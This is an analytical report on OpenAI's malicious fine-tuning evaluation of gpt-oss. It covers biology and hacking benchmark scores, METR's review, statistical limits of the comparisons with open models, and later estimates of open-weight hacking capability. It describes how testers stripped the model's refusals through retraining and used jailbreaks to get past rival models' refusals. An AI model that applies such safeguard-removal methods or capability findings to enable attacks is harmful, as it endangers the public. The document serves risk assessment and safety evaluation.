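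The five simulated networks were harder. The model had to plan an attack and carry out a series of steps, such as breaking into a shopping website and moving from one machine to the next. OpenAI rated four of the networks easy and one medium, and expected a security professional to be able to complete all five. Every model scored 0%. According to OpenAI's paper, some models had some success when OpenAI gave them a rough plan, but according to the model card, none solved a scenario even then.

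gpt-oss improved less at hacking than at biology because removing refusals and adding web search, which had helped in biology, were not much use. The original model never refused OpenAI's hacking tasks. After retraining, it did not try to search the web in 74% of attempts, and searching helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures came from misjudging how long commands would take, having trouble with its tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, rather than from the security work itself. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out long tasks, so a little more training on puzzles did not fix these problems.

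OpenAI also tried training the model on successful solutions from a stronger model and having it choose between several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four points. Repeated attempts were more promising for a patient attacker. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. That many failures would probably alert the owner of a live system, but they would not matter to someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer.

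Every model scored zero, which shows that the ability was missing in August 2025 but not how far away it was. AISI later ran a different test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, and that no earlier model had completed it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* recorded an average success rate of 100% for that model on the security company's own simulated network attacks. These models are much stronger than gpt-oss, and their success does not make gpt-oss any better at hacking. But a developer that repeated OpenAI's procedure on a new open model could no longer expect every score to be zero.

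Attackers may also learn to get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. AISI found that models solved more hacking tasks when given more computing power, and that newer models gained more from this than older ones. OpenAI used fairly simple tools around the model and had no examples of real, previously unknown security flaws in its training data. OpenAI says its hacking scores are probably "lower bounds" on what the model can do, which is hard to reconcile with Wallace's "upper bound". The retraining took more skill than most attackers have, but the software around the model was basic, so the result is better described as an estimate than as an upper or lower bound.

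### How much does the comparison with o3 show?

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both biology and hacking, so if even a retrained gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, it should be below High too. For the biology comparison, OpenAI had removed o3's refusals but had not retrained it to be more dangerous. That retraining was unnecessary because the purpose was to compare gpt-oss with a level of performance that OpenAI had already judged.

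How reassuring this is depends on how far o3 was below the High threshold. In hacking, OpenAI judged both o3 and the newer ChatGPT Agent to be well below it. In biology, o3 seems to have been only slightly below it. METR describes o3 as close to High and notes that it had exceeded the expert baselines on three of the four biology tests OpenAI then used, all except ProtocolQA. (That count presumably uses the 63% baseline for Tacit Knowledge, since no model in OpenAI's model card reached 80%.) On TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added later, o3 also scored below the experts.

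In July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, without finding that the model had definitely crossed the threshold. In practice, OpenAI's boundary therefore lay somewhere between o3, which it had cleared, and ChatGPT Agent. But o3 was the only closed model it chose to compare with the retrained gpt-oss. Including ChatGPT Agent in the comparison would have shown which of the two the retrained model was closer to.

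The tests also don't directly measure what defines High in biology, which is how much a model helps novices. OpenAI tested how well the model itself answered questions and compared it with experts. A novice might get a great deal of help from a model that is worse than an expert, or might still fail at the practical work with help from one that beats experts on written questions. OpenAI calls most of its tests proxies and accepts that they cover only some of the important steps.

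A more direct test is to measure how much better novices do with the model than without it. Scale AI, which provides data and evaluations to AI developers, has described such a study, with ten biology tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several leading models, including o3, did significantly better on nearly all the tasks than novices who had only the internet. This makes it harder to conclude that a model gives novices little help just because it does worse than experts. But the participants could use models besides o3, and they worked entirely on computers, so the study cannot show that o3 should have been rated High or that anyone could have used it to make a pathogen.

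### METR's review

METR reviewed the method but did not test gpt-oss. OpenAI gave it an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run of the method on o4-mini. METR and the other outside reviewers then questioned the researchers. OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned catastrophic risk, would either improve the elicitation or add tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or take a position on whether OpenAI should release the weights.

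Within those limits, the review improved the work. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI added training on faulty laboratory procedures because METR had asked for practice material closer to ProtocolQA. It also corrected ProtocolQA, which had overestimated performance, and retested all the models on it. Other changes clarified what resources the attacker had and how many of the original model's failures were refusals.

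By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of METR's six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth. In its table, METR credits OpenAI with eight of its 17 recommendations overall: five of the seven on elicitation, two of the six on additional tests, and one of the remaining four. METR also writes that OpenAI claims nine of the 17 in its model card, but the nine in the card are urgent recommendations from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang combined. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered urgent.

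OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High. METR wanted to know, for example, which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it decides holistically, considering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

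Different reasonable rules for rating a model High would give different answers for gpt-oss. It fell short on two of the five tests if a model must match experts on all of them, but it passed if a model only has to match individual experts on most. OpenAI's model card names the experts' 36.4% as an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, but outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI weighs one test against another, or whether it chose that figure before seeing the models' scores. METR acknowledges that setting thresholds in advance is difficult when a developer keeps adding tests, and suggests that OpenAI could share each update with the public or outside reviewers before using it.

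One reviewer urged OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, arguing that ProtocolQA detects something its other tests miss and that removing it would leave a major gap. Without ProtocolQA, o3 would have exceeded the expert baseline on every biology test in the original set, and the case for rating it below High would have rested almost entirely on the new TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI was probably right to keep a test of an important skill, but a lot depended on that one benchmark. Both troubleshooting tests appear in OpenAI's later documentation for GPT-5.2-Codex.

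METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions but made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to how OpenAI's response to the recommendation about clear criteria differed between the draft and the published paper. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The edit left outsiders with less information on the question where they most needed it.

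### The Safety Advisory Group's decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in biology or hacking, even after retraining with OpenAI's own methods. OpenAI did not try malicious fine-tuning for the framework's third category, the ability to speed up AI research, because it thought the model was too far from High for a little extra training to matter. The ordinary tests supported that judgement, since o3 and o4-mini still scored higher.

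OpenAI's researchers state that their paper did not aim to determine the risk conclusively. In the original paper, they wrote that the results as a whole contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the abstract of the version for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, they instead wrote that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

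## Was gpt-oss fairly compared with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2?

OpenAI concluded that even a retrained gpt-oss fell short of High, then asked whether releasing gpt-oss would "significantly advance the frontier of biological capabilities in open foundation models". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says it would not. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the retrained gpt-oss without being retrained itself. OpenAI's framework did not require this comparison, but OpenAI treated it as more important than in earlier releases because a developer can do little about misuse once the weights are out.

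The evidence supports the claim that gpt-oss adds little beyond existing open models fairly well for written knowledge of biology. The support is weaker for troubleshooting failed experiments, where gpt-oss scored higher than every rival both before and after retraining. OpenAI gave the rivals less help than it gave gpt-oss, which probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. But the tests were too small to show that the models were equally capable. OpenAI did not compare gpt-oss with any other open model on hacking.

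### The models and the test conditions

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, a reasoning version of Qwen3, came out during the evaluation, and OpenAI added them. Kimi K2 had been available for less than a month when OpenAI released gpt-oss.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss as released, with its refusals removed, with web browsing added, and after further training on biology. It did not retrain the rival models or give them web browsing. When a rival refused to answer, OpenAI used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, and kept sampling until it got a response that was not a refusal. The first version of the model card did not mention the jailbreaks, but OpenAI later added a sentence about them. Without the jailbreaks, refusals would have lowered the rivals' scores and made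 gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

The scores below are percentages from OpenAI's research paper. Only the fully retrained gpt-oss could browse the web.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss, refusals removed | gpt-oss, fully retrained | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 |
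| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the second column is a better measure of the model's knowledge before further training.

### Where gpt-oss was ahead

The other models scored about as well as gpt-oss on the tests that mostly measure knowledge. The retrained gpt-oss scored about a point higher than Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge. R1 and Qwen3 scored higher than gpt-oss on Gryphon Free Response, though OpenAI considers those differences to be within noise. These results support OpenAI's answer, especially because the other models had no browsing and no extra biology training.

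gpt-oss did better than the rivals on both troubleshooting tests. Its lead of 4.4 points over R1 on ProtocolQA could easily be chance. Removing the refusals lowered gpt-oss's own score on that test by 4 points, even though the questions are harmless and the model had seldom refused them.

The lead on TroubleshootingBench is harder to dismiss. The retrained gpt-oss scored 7.3 points, or about 40%, higher than R1. Even the released version, without browsing or extra training, scored 4.6 points higher than the best rival. According to OpenAI, both versions beat the competing models by a statistically significant margin.

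This is the best evidence against OpenAI's answer, because novices are likely to get stuck at troubleshooting and gpt-oss could not have memorised these procedures. The experts' score of 36.4% was OpenAI's indicative threshold. R1, the best open rival, was 18 points below it and the retrained gpt-oss was about 11 points below, so gpt-oss closed roughly two-fifths of the gap. Although gpt-oss was too weak at troubleshooting to count as High, it was still the best open model at it, and that is the relevant fact for judging how much the release added.

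In OpenAI's favour, gpt-oss got about three in four of these questions wrong, compared with four in five for R1. An attacker relying on either model would usually receive bad advice. gpt-oss's extra correct answers would help most if the attacker could recognise them, for example by testing each suggestion in the laboratory. A novice might run out of time, money or materials before finding the right one.

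OpenAI said Kimi K2 and Qwen3 confirmed that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. Including them made a large difference on Tacit Knowledge, where gpt-oss would have led by 7 points if compared only with R1. On the two troubleshooting tests, both newer models scored below R1, so including them did not reduce gpt-oss's lead. OpenAI's summary fits the knowledge tests much better than the troubleshooting tests.

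Part of the difficulty is that OpenAI did not define a "significant" advance. A difference can be statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation, and still be too small to matter to an attacker. OpenAI reported a statistically significant lead on TroubleshootingBench but still answered no to its question, so it must have judged the lead small in practical terms. It wrote that the retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models and might add a small amount of new biological capability. It did not say how large a lead would have changed its answer.

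### The effect of retraining only gpt-oss

OpenAI listed several reasons to treat its estimate of marginal risk as noisy:

- gpt-oss's standing against other models depends on the test, and most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for steps that matter to an attacker.
- OpenAI lacked the capacity to retrain every rival as it had retrained gpt-oss.
- The margins of error on some tests are several percentage points wide.
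- Test scores leave out other differences between models, such as how easily people can fine-tune and run them and how often they make things up.

On the lack of retraining, OpenAI replied that most differences in set-up probably favoured gpt-oss, so a higher score for a rival would be stronger evidence that the rival was more capable. It also acknowledged that it was underestimating what the rivals could do in the worst case.

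The reply is sound for Gryphon Free Response, where two rivals beat gpt-oss even though gpt-oss had every advantage. It is less useful for the tests that gpt-oss won, because the extra help might account for some or all of the lead. Still, OpenAI was arguing that gpt-oss adds little, so it had a reason to get as much as possible out of the rivals and as little as possible out of gpt-oss. It did the opposite, so the error makes gpt-oss seem to add more than it does.

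The Tacit Knowledge results suggest that much of gpt-oss's lead came from browsing, which raised its score from 67.0 to 75.4. Further training on biology added only another 0.3. OpenAI used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on R1, as a stand-in for R1 with browsing. According to a published summary of OpenAI's paper, Perplexity Deep Research scored 50.6 on SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, compared with 44.1 for R1 without browsing and 53.6 for the retrained gpt-oss. An attacker who connected R1 to a search engine could probably have got much of the same improvement.

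Perplexity Deep Research is an imperfect stand-in. OpenAI inferred that it used R1 based on press coverage and posts by Perplexity's chief executive, which date from early 2025, before R1-0528 existed. Perplexity may also have trained the model further, so the gain may not come from browsing alone.

A rough calculation suggests what equal treatment might have done on OpenAI's own tests. Start with gpt-oss after OpenAI had removed its refusals. Browsing and biology training then added 8.7 points on Tacit Knowledge, 9.0 on Gryphon Free Response, 5.7 on ProtocolQA and 2.0 on TroubleshootingBench. If R1 had gained exactly as much, the results would have been:

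| Test | gpt-oss, fully retrained | R1 with the same gains |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 75.7 | 77.4 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 71.5 | 83.4 |
| ProtocolQA | 28.2 | 29.5 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 25.7 | 20.4 |

R1 would have scored higher than gpt-oss on every test except TroubleshootingBench. Uneven treatment of the models can therefore explain most of gpt-oss's apparent advantage, but it does not readily explain the lead on TroubleshootingBench, most of which existed before the retraining.

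The assumption of equal gains is only a guess. Comparing all the models without retraining or browsing doesn't require it. In that comparison, which OpenAI calls the closest match to the conditions it gave the other open models, gpt-oss with its refusals removed scored below all three rivals on Gryphon Free Response and slightly below them on Tacit Knowledge. But these scores show only how the models compare before anyone modifies them. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss mainly because attackers can modify an open model, and two models with the same score today may respond very differently to the same training.

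OpenAI's training system may suit gpt-oss better than models built elsewhere, so gpt-oss could gain more from it than its rivals. But gpt-oss had already been through so much of that training before release that it may have had less left to gain.

The rivals may have an advantage because they are larger. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Dangerous capability rose substantially, especially in the larger models. R1 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 about a trillion, compared with 117 billion for gpt-oss. However, much of the increase in capability may come from ending refusals, which OpenAI had already bypassed with jailbreaks. The result is a reason to test large rivals after retraining, but it does not show how R1 would have performed.

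OpenAI could have learned a good deal by retraining just one rival model. R1 would have been the natural choice because it was the best open rival at troubleshooting and had been available the longest. If retraining had raised R1's score on TroubleshootingBench to gpt-oss's level, it would have removed the main evidence against OpenAI's answer. Giving all three rivals a browser would have taken even less work, but OpenAI would have learned less about troubleshooting, because browsing raised gpt-oss's score there by only about a point.

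### SecureBio's tests

In SecureBio's four outside tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than R1 with a browser, and R1 without a browser did worse. The retrained gpt-oss also generally did better than R1 in SecureBio's longer design tasks and manual examination.

The published summary of OpenAI's paper also gives scores for SecureBio's other tests, and the effect of browsing on R1's score depended heavily on the test. On questions about rare specialist knowledge, the retrained gpt-oss scored about 48%, while R1 scored about 27% without browsing and 43% with it. Letting R1 browse therefore cut gpt-oss's lead from about 21 points to about 5. On a test of basic molecular biology, browsing raised R1's score by only about a point, so leaving it out would have changed the comparison very little.

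These models' scores were close together, but not because the specialist questions had become too easy. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on the same benchmark, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 came out, so the only outside tests of gpt-oss against an open model used DeepSeek-R1. They found gpt-oss modestly ahead. OpenAI then compared gpt-oss with the two newer models itself, partly because the software used to let R1 browse had introduced some uncertainty. It judged them competitive with the retrained version of gpt-oss. In its tests, they were competitive in knowledge but not in troubleshooting.

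### Matched on every test, but by different models

OpenAI wrote that on most tests there was already some open model at or near gpt-oss's score. This is a weaker claim than it may appear, because the matching model can change from one test to the next. Suppose two existing open models, A and B, and a new one get these invented scores:

| Model | Planning | Finding materials | Troubleshooting | Average |
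|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 45 | 58 | 42 | 48 |
| New model | 60 | 58 | 50 | 56 |

The new model does not beat the best existing score on any test, but its average is 6 points higher than A's and 8 points higher than B's. No model previously available for download did so well across all the tests. An attacker who has to succeed at all three stages would be better off with the new model than with A or B alone.

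OpenAI's results have some of this pattern. Kimi K2 was the best rival on Tacit Knowledge, Qwen3 on Gryphon Free Response and R1 on the two troubleshooting tests. Averaged over the four tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored 50.3, against 46.3 for R1, 45.9 for Qwen3 and 43.7 for Kimi K2. An imaginary rival with the best score on each test would have averaged 48.4. Comparing gpt-oss with this imaginary model, instead of with R1, cuts its average lead from about 4 points to about 2. (Averaging treats the tests as equally important, which is arbitrary, and the uneven treatment inflates gpt-oss's figure. With refusals removed but no browsing, it averaged 43.9.)

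One reply is that an attacker could download several models, using A for planning and B for finding materials, and so get everything the new model offers. This objection is reasonable for a skilled attacker who has tested the models and knows which one to trust for each step. But if A and B give a novice different advice, the novice has to know which is right, and someone who can judge that needs the models less. The novice could also ask both models everything and try each answer, but this would mean more failed attempts.

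An outside reviewer suggested that OpenAI test a different combination of models, measuring how well an open model could fill in where a closed model refused to answer. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the results would show little about real malicious tasks. That is a fair objection to running the test on those questions. But the reviewer recognised that what an attacker can do depends on all the available models, and OpenAI could have applied the same idea to combinations of open models.

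Choosing the best rival separately for each test also tends to select scores that were raised by luck. Suppose three rivals each have a true success rate of 40%, and each answers 52 questions once. The standard error of each score is about 7 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the three scores will average almost 6 points above 40. A new model that was truly 6 points better than all three would then look, on average, about equal to the best rival. Using the same questions for every model reduces this effect but does not remove it, because the models share only the luck that comes from the choice of questions.

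### Why "within noise" does not mean equal

OpenAI described the retrained gpt-oss as within noise of the rivals on one test, and within noise of the best open models or marginally above them overall. A result within noise may mean that the models are about equal, or that the test was too small to detect a difference between them. In the second case, the result is little evidence of how large the difference is.

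TroubleshootingBench has 52 questions in the set that OpenAI used to compare models with experts. Suppose two models each get about 40% of 52 questions right, with one answer per question, and treat the two sets of answers as independent samples. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 52) ≈ 0.096, or 9.6 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 19 points, either way. If the models got the same score, the data would still be compatible with the new one being 19 points better or worse. Reporting "no significant difference" would be accurate but of little help to someone deciding whether to release the new model.

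ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so it is more precise, but still not precise enough to show that gpt-oss is better than R1. Under the same assumptions, gpt-oss leads by 4.4 points, give or take 12, so the true lead could be zero or as much as 16 points.

The same arithmetic makes OpenAI's finding on TroubleshootingBench look puzzling. At scores around 20%, the interval for a difference on 52 questions is still about 16 points either way, so a 7-point lead should not be statistically significant. OpenAI presumably had each model answer every question many times, which gives narrower intervals. For the hacking tests, it calculated intervals by resampling a model's attempts at each question while keeping the questions the same. If it did that in biology too, it has good evidence that gpt-oss does better than its rivals on these 52 questions, but weaker evidence that it would do better on a new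 set. Gpt-oss led all three rivals both before and after retraining, so a real advantage is more likely than not, though its size is quite uncertain.

To show that two models are about equal, OpenAI would have needed an equivalence test, which checks whether two scores differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. The usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and see whether it lies entirely within the margin. This is equivalent to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the new model is better by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is worse by that much.

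With a margin of 5 points and scores near 40%, the interval can be no wider than 5 points either way, and the number of questions needed is

0.48 × (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 520,

where 0.48 is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6. That is ten times as many as the 52 on TroubleshootingBench. It is also a bare minimum, because with 520 questions two models would pass only if their observed scores were almost identical. To have an 80% chance of passing when the models really are equal, testers would need about 1,640 questions.

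A release decision depends mainly on whether the new model is better than the old one, so testers could check only for that, which would reduce the number of questions needed from 1,640 to about 1,190. They could also compare the models question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and if the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, this method halves the number needed. Even with both changes, testers would need about 600 questions, and the largest biology test whose size OpenAI gives has 350.

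A convincing equivalence test would also require several decisions before anyone saw the scores:

1. The developer fixes the margin and explains why a smaller difference would not matter to an attacker. Five points may be a reasonable margin on a test where models score 70%. On TroubleshootingBench it would be more than a quarter of R1's score.
2. It names the existing model that it will use as the baseline. If it means to claim that several models together match the new one, it tests them in combination.
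3. It gives the baseline model the same tools, retraining and number of attempts as the new one.
4. It requires the new model to stay within the margin on each test of a hard step, so that good agreement on easy questions cannot hide a lead in troubleshooting.

OpenAI did none of this for the comparison with open models, but it did not claim to have shown equivalence, and it warned that the noise made it hard to conclude definitively whether two models were comparable. It asked whether gpt-oss was a significant advance, which is easier to answer than whether gpt-oss was equal to its rivals. Answering that still requires an upper limit on how far ahead gpt-oss might be, and on troubleshooting the available limit is too high to confidently rule out a significant advance.

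### No comparison with open models on hacking

For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, because even the most capable models then released were well below High in this area. That is a good reason to think gpt-oss was also below High, but it doesn't show whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than the models people could already download.

The retrained gpt-oss came within three points of o3 on the professional-level hacking puzzles. If R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 were about as good as gpt-oss, it added little to what open models could already do. If they were far behind o3, gpt-oss was a large advance for open models, even though it was far below High. OpenAI published no scores that would settle this.

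OpenAI asked only about biological capabilities, so its answer was accurate as worded. Some readers thought it covered more, including thezvi, who incorrectly wrote that OpenAI had also cited Qwen3 and Kimi K2 as comparable models in cybersecurity. In the abstract of its 2026 conference paper, OpenAI made such misreadings more likely by calling the net new harm from the release limited without restricting the claim to biology.

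A comparison on hacking was feasible because OpenAI already had the puzzles and simulated networks, and the rival models were free to download. AISI has since tested two later open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on individual hacking skills and multi-step attacks against simulated networks.

### Outside assessments

In its review, METR (2025) did not endorse this comparison. None of its six urgent recommendations concerned the rival open models.

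In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that the tests "pretty strongly indicate" that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models at helping with biological harm. He was less convinced that it was safe in absolute terms. He put the chance that people would later see gpt-oss as having met the High threshold at about 25%, and guessed that the release would cause perhaps 2,000 extra deaths in expectation from bioterrorism. He still tentatively supported the release because he expected it to save more lives in the longer term. The estimate of deaths is a personal guess with no published calculation behind it, but it shows that someone can think a model is little better than its rivals and still expect its release to do considerable harm.

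A commenter on Greenblatt's post thought gpt-oss was weaker than it looked in OpenAI's comparison. The commenter said OpenAI had tuned the model to do well on standard benchmarks, and that on private or unusual ones it often did worse than the largest Qwen models and sometimes worse than much smaller ones. Greenblatt found this plausible but replied that competing open models were probably tuned to benchmarks too. If the commenter is right, gpt-oss added even less beyond existing open models than OpenAI thought. The lead gpt-oss had on TroubleshootingBench is some evidence against this, since that test was new and its procedures were not public.

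Another commenter, who had laboratory experience, objected to the tests themselves because growing a pathogen takes physical skills that are hard to describe or test in writing, such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample. This objection applies equally to gpt-oss and its rivals, so it doesn't suggest that OpenAI favoured either. But it means a lead of a few points on a written test might correspond to a large difference in the laboratory or to none.

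Some critics of OpenAI and of open releases were fairly positive. Steven Adler, who had criticised OpenAI for dropping an earlier commitment to this kind of testing, praised it for fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback and publishing which recommendations it had followed. David Manheim, who opposes open releases of the most advanced models, supported OpenAI's conclusion. He thought gpt-oss was unlikely to be more useful to attackers than the models other providers already offered without monitoring. But he also criticised the baseline, saying those existing models could already enable bioterrorism.

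The most direct criticism of the comparison came from thezvi, who saw "a potentially substantial jump" in OpenAI's chart for one of the tests, where OpenAI had seen no significant advance. OpenAI had apparently required that even a retrained model stay below High and not be substantially more dangerous than what was already available. thezvi approved of this rule, provided that OpenAI would really have held the model back if it had failed. The rule's weak point was the word "substantially". OpenAI had released a model because it was better than the existing ones but not by too much, and the next developer could do the same with gpt-oss as part of the baseline.

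## How capable are the open models that now serve as the baseline?

The models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss in August 2025 are a poor guide to what an attacker can download now. By autumn 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly as good at hacking as the best closed models had been four to eight months earlier. On one test, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. Outside testers have measured this progress in hacking fairly well, but they have published very little on biology, the only area in which OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models.

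### The government tests of 2025

Much of the public testing of Chinese open models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025, it reported on three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including gpt-oss. On hacking and software engineering, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. In November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's successor to Kimi K2, and published its scores alongside the earlier ones. Together, the scores provide part of the hacking comparison that OpenAI left out.

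| Test (% of tasks solved) | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws) | 42.2 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 49.5 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 42.6 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.2 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |

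DeepSeek's R1-0528 was OpenAI's main point of comparison in biology. gpt-oss beat it by 6 points on one hacking test and 14 on the other, despite having less scientific knowledge. Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months after gpt-oss, beat gpt-oss on only one of the two tests. gpt-oss was therefore probably better at hacking than DeepSeek's open models of the time, though still far below the High threshold. CAISI's table has no margins of error and leaves out the original Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, so it doesn't show whether gpt-oss led all the open models. The November evaluation included only one Qwen model, which was tested for political censorship.

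CAISI works in a political setting. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented its DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek's next major model, and the UK's AISI later reported similar results for another Chinese model.

### Estimates of the lag

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. To combine scores from different tests, CAISI treats each model as a student with some level of ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with some difficulty, δ. The chance that model i solves task j is then

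p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, then compares the new model's ability with the trend for leading American models. On its scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

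In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro looked about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, put it level with GPT-5, then eight months old. A developer that uses a rival's open model as a baseline and relies on its maker's scores may therefore overestimate the capabilities people can already download, and so underestimate what its own release would add.

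Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. The assessment found it similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, and similar at hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

UK AISI's results for hacking were similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 "narrow" tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro was five months behind. In AISI's unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

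Open models lagged further on long attacks. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than a closed model that was already behind the frontier seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

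Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In the most recent estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it six to seven months behind closed models on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI.

| Open model | What was measured | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 | UK AISI |
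| GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 | Barry |

Only AISI's figures show the gap narrowing on roughly the same kind of test. Barry's estimate is longer than AISI's for GLM-5.2, but it comes from a different test, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

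A lag in months also doesn't show how much capabilities improved in that time. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to a closed model from February 2026. Two months after that model, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which scored 57% in CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%. An open model four months behind the frontier could therefore be far less dangerous, but a single release could close most of that gap.

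Open models are cheaper to run, which partly makes up for their lower capability. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, though repeated runs won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

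Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of K3's hacking ability on 23 July. K3 was better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model, and much worse than the best American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
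| Flaws on which the model took full control | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench tests a model on 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model earns credit for reaching successive milestones, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice on the target. K3's 32% came entirely from the earlier milestones. It never reached the last one, which lets an attacker take over the target, so the practical difference between K3 and the American models is larger than the difference in their scores.

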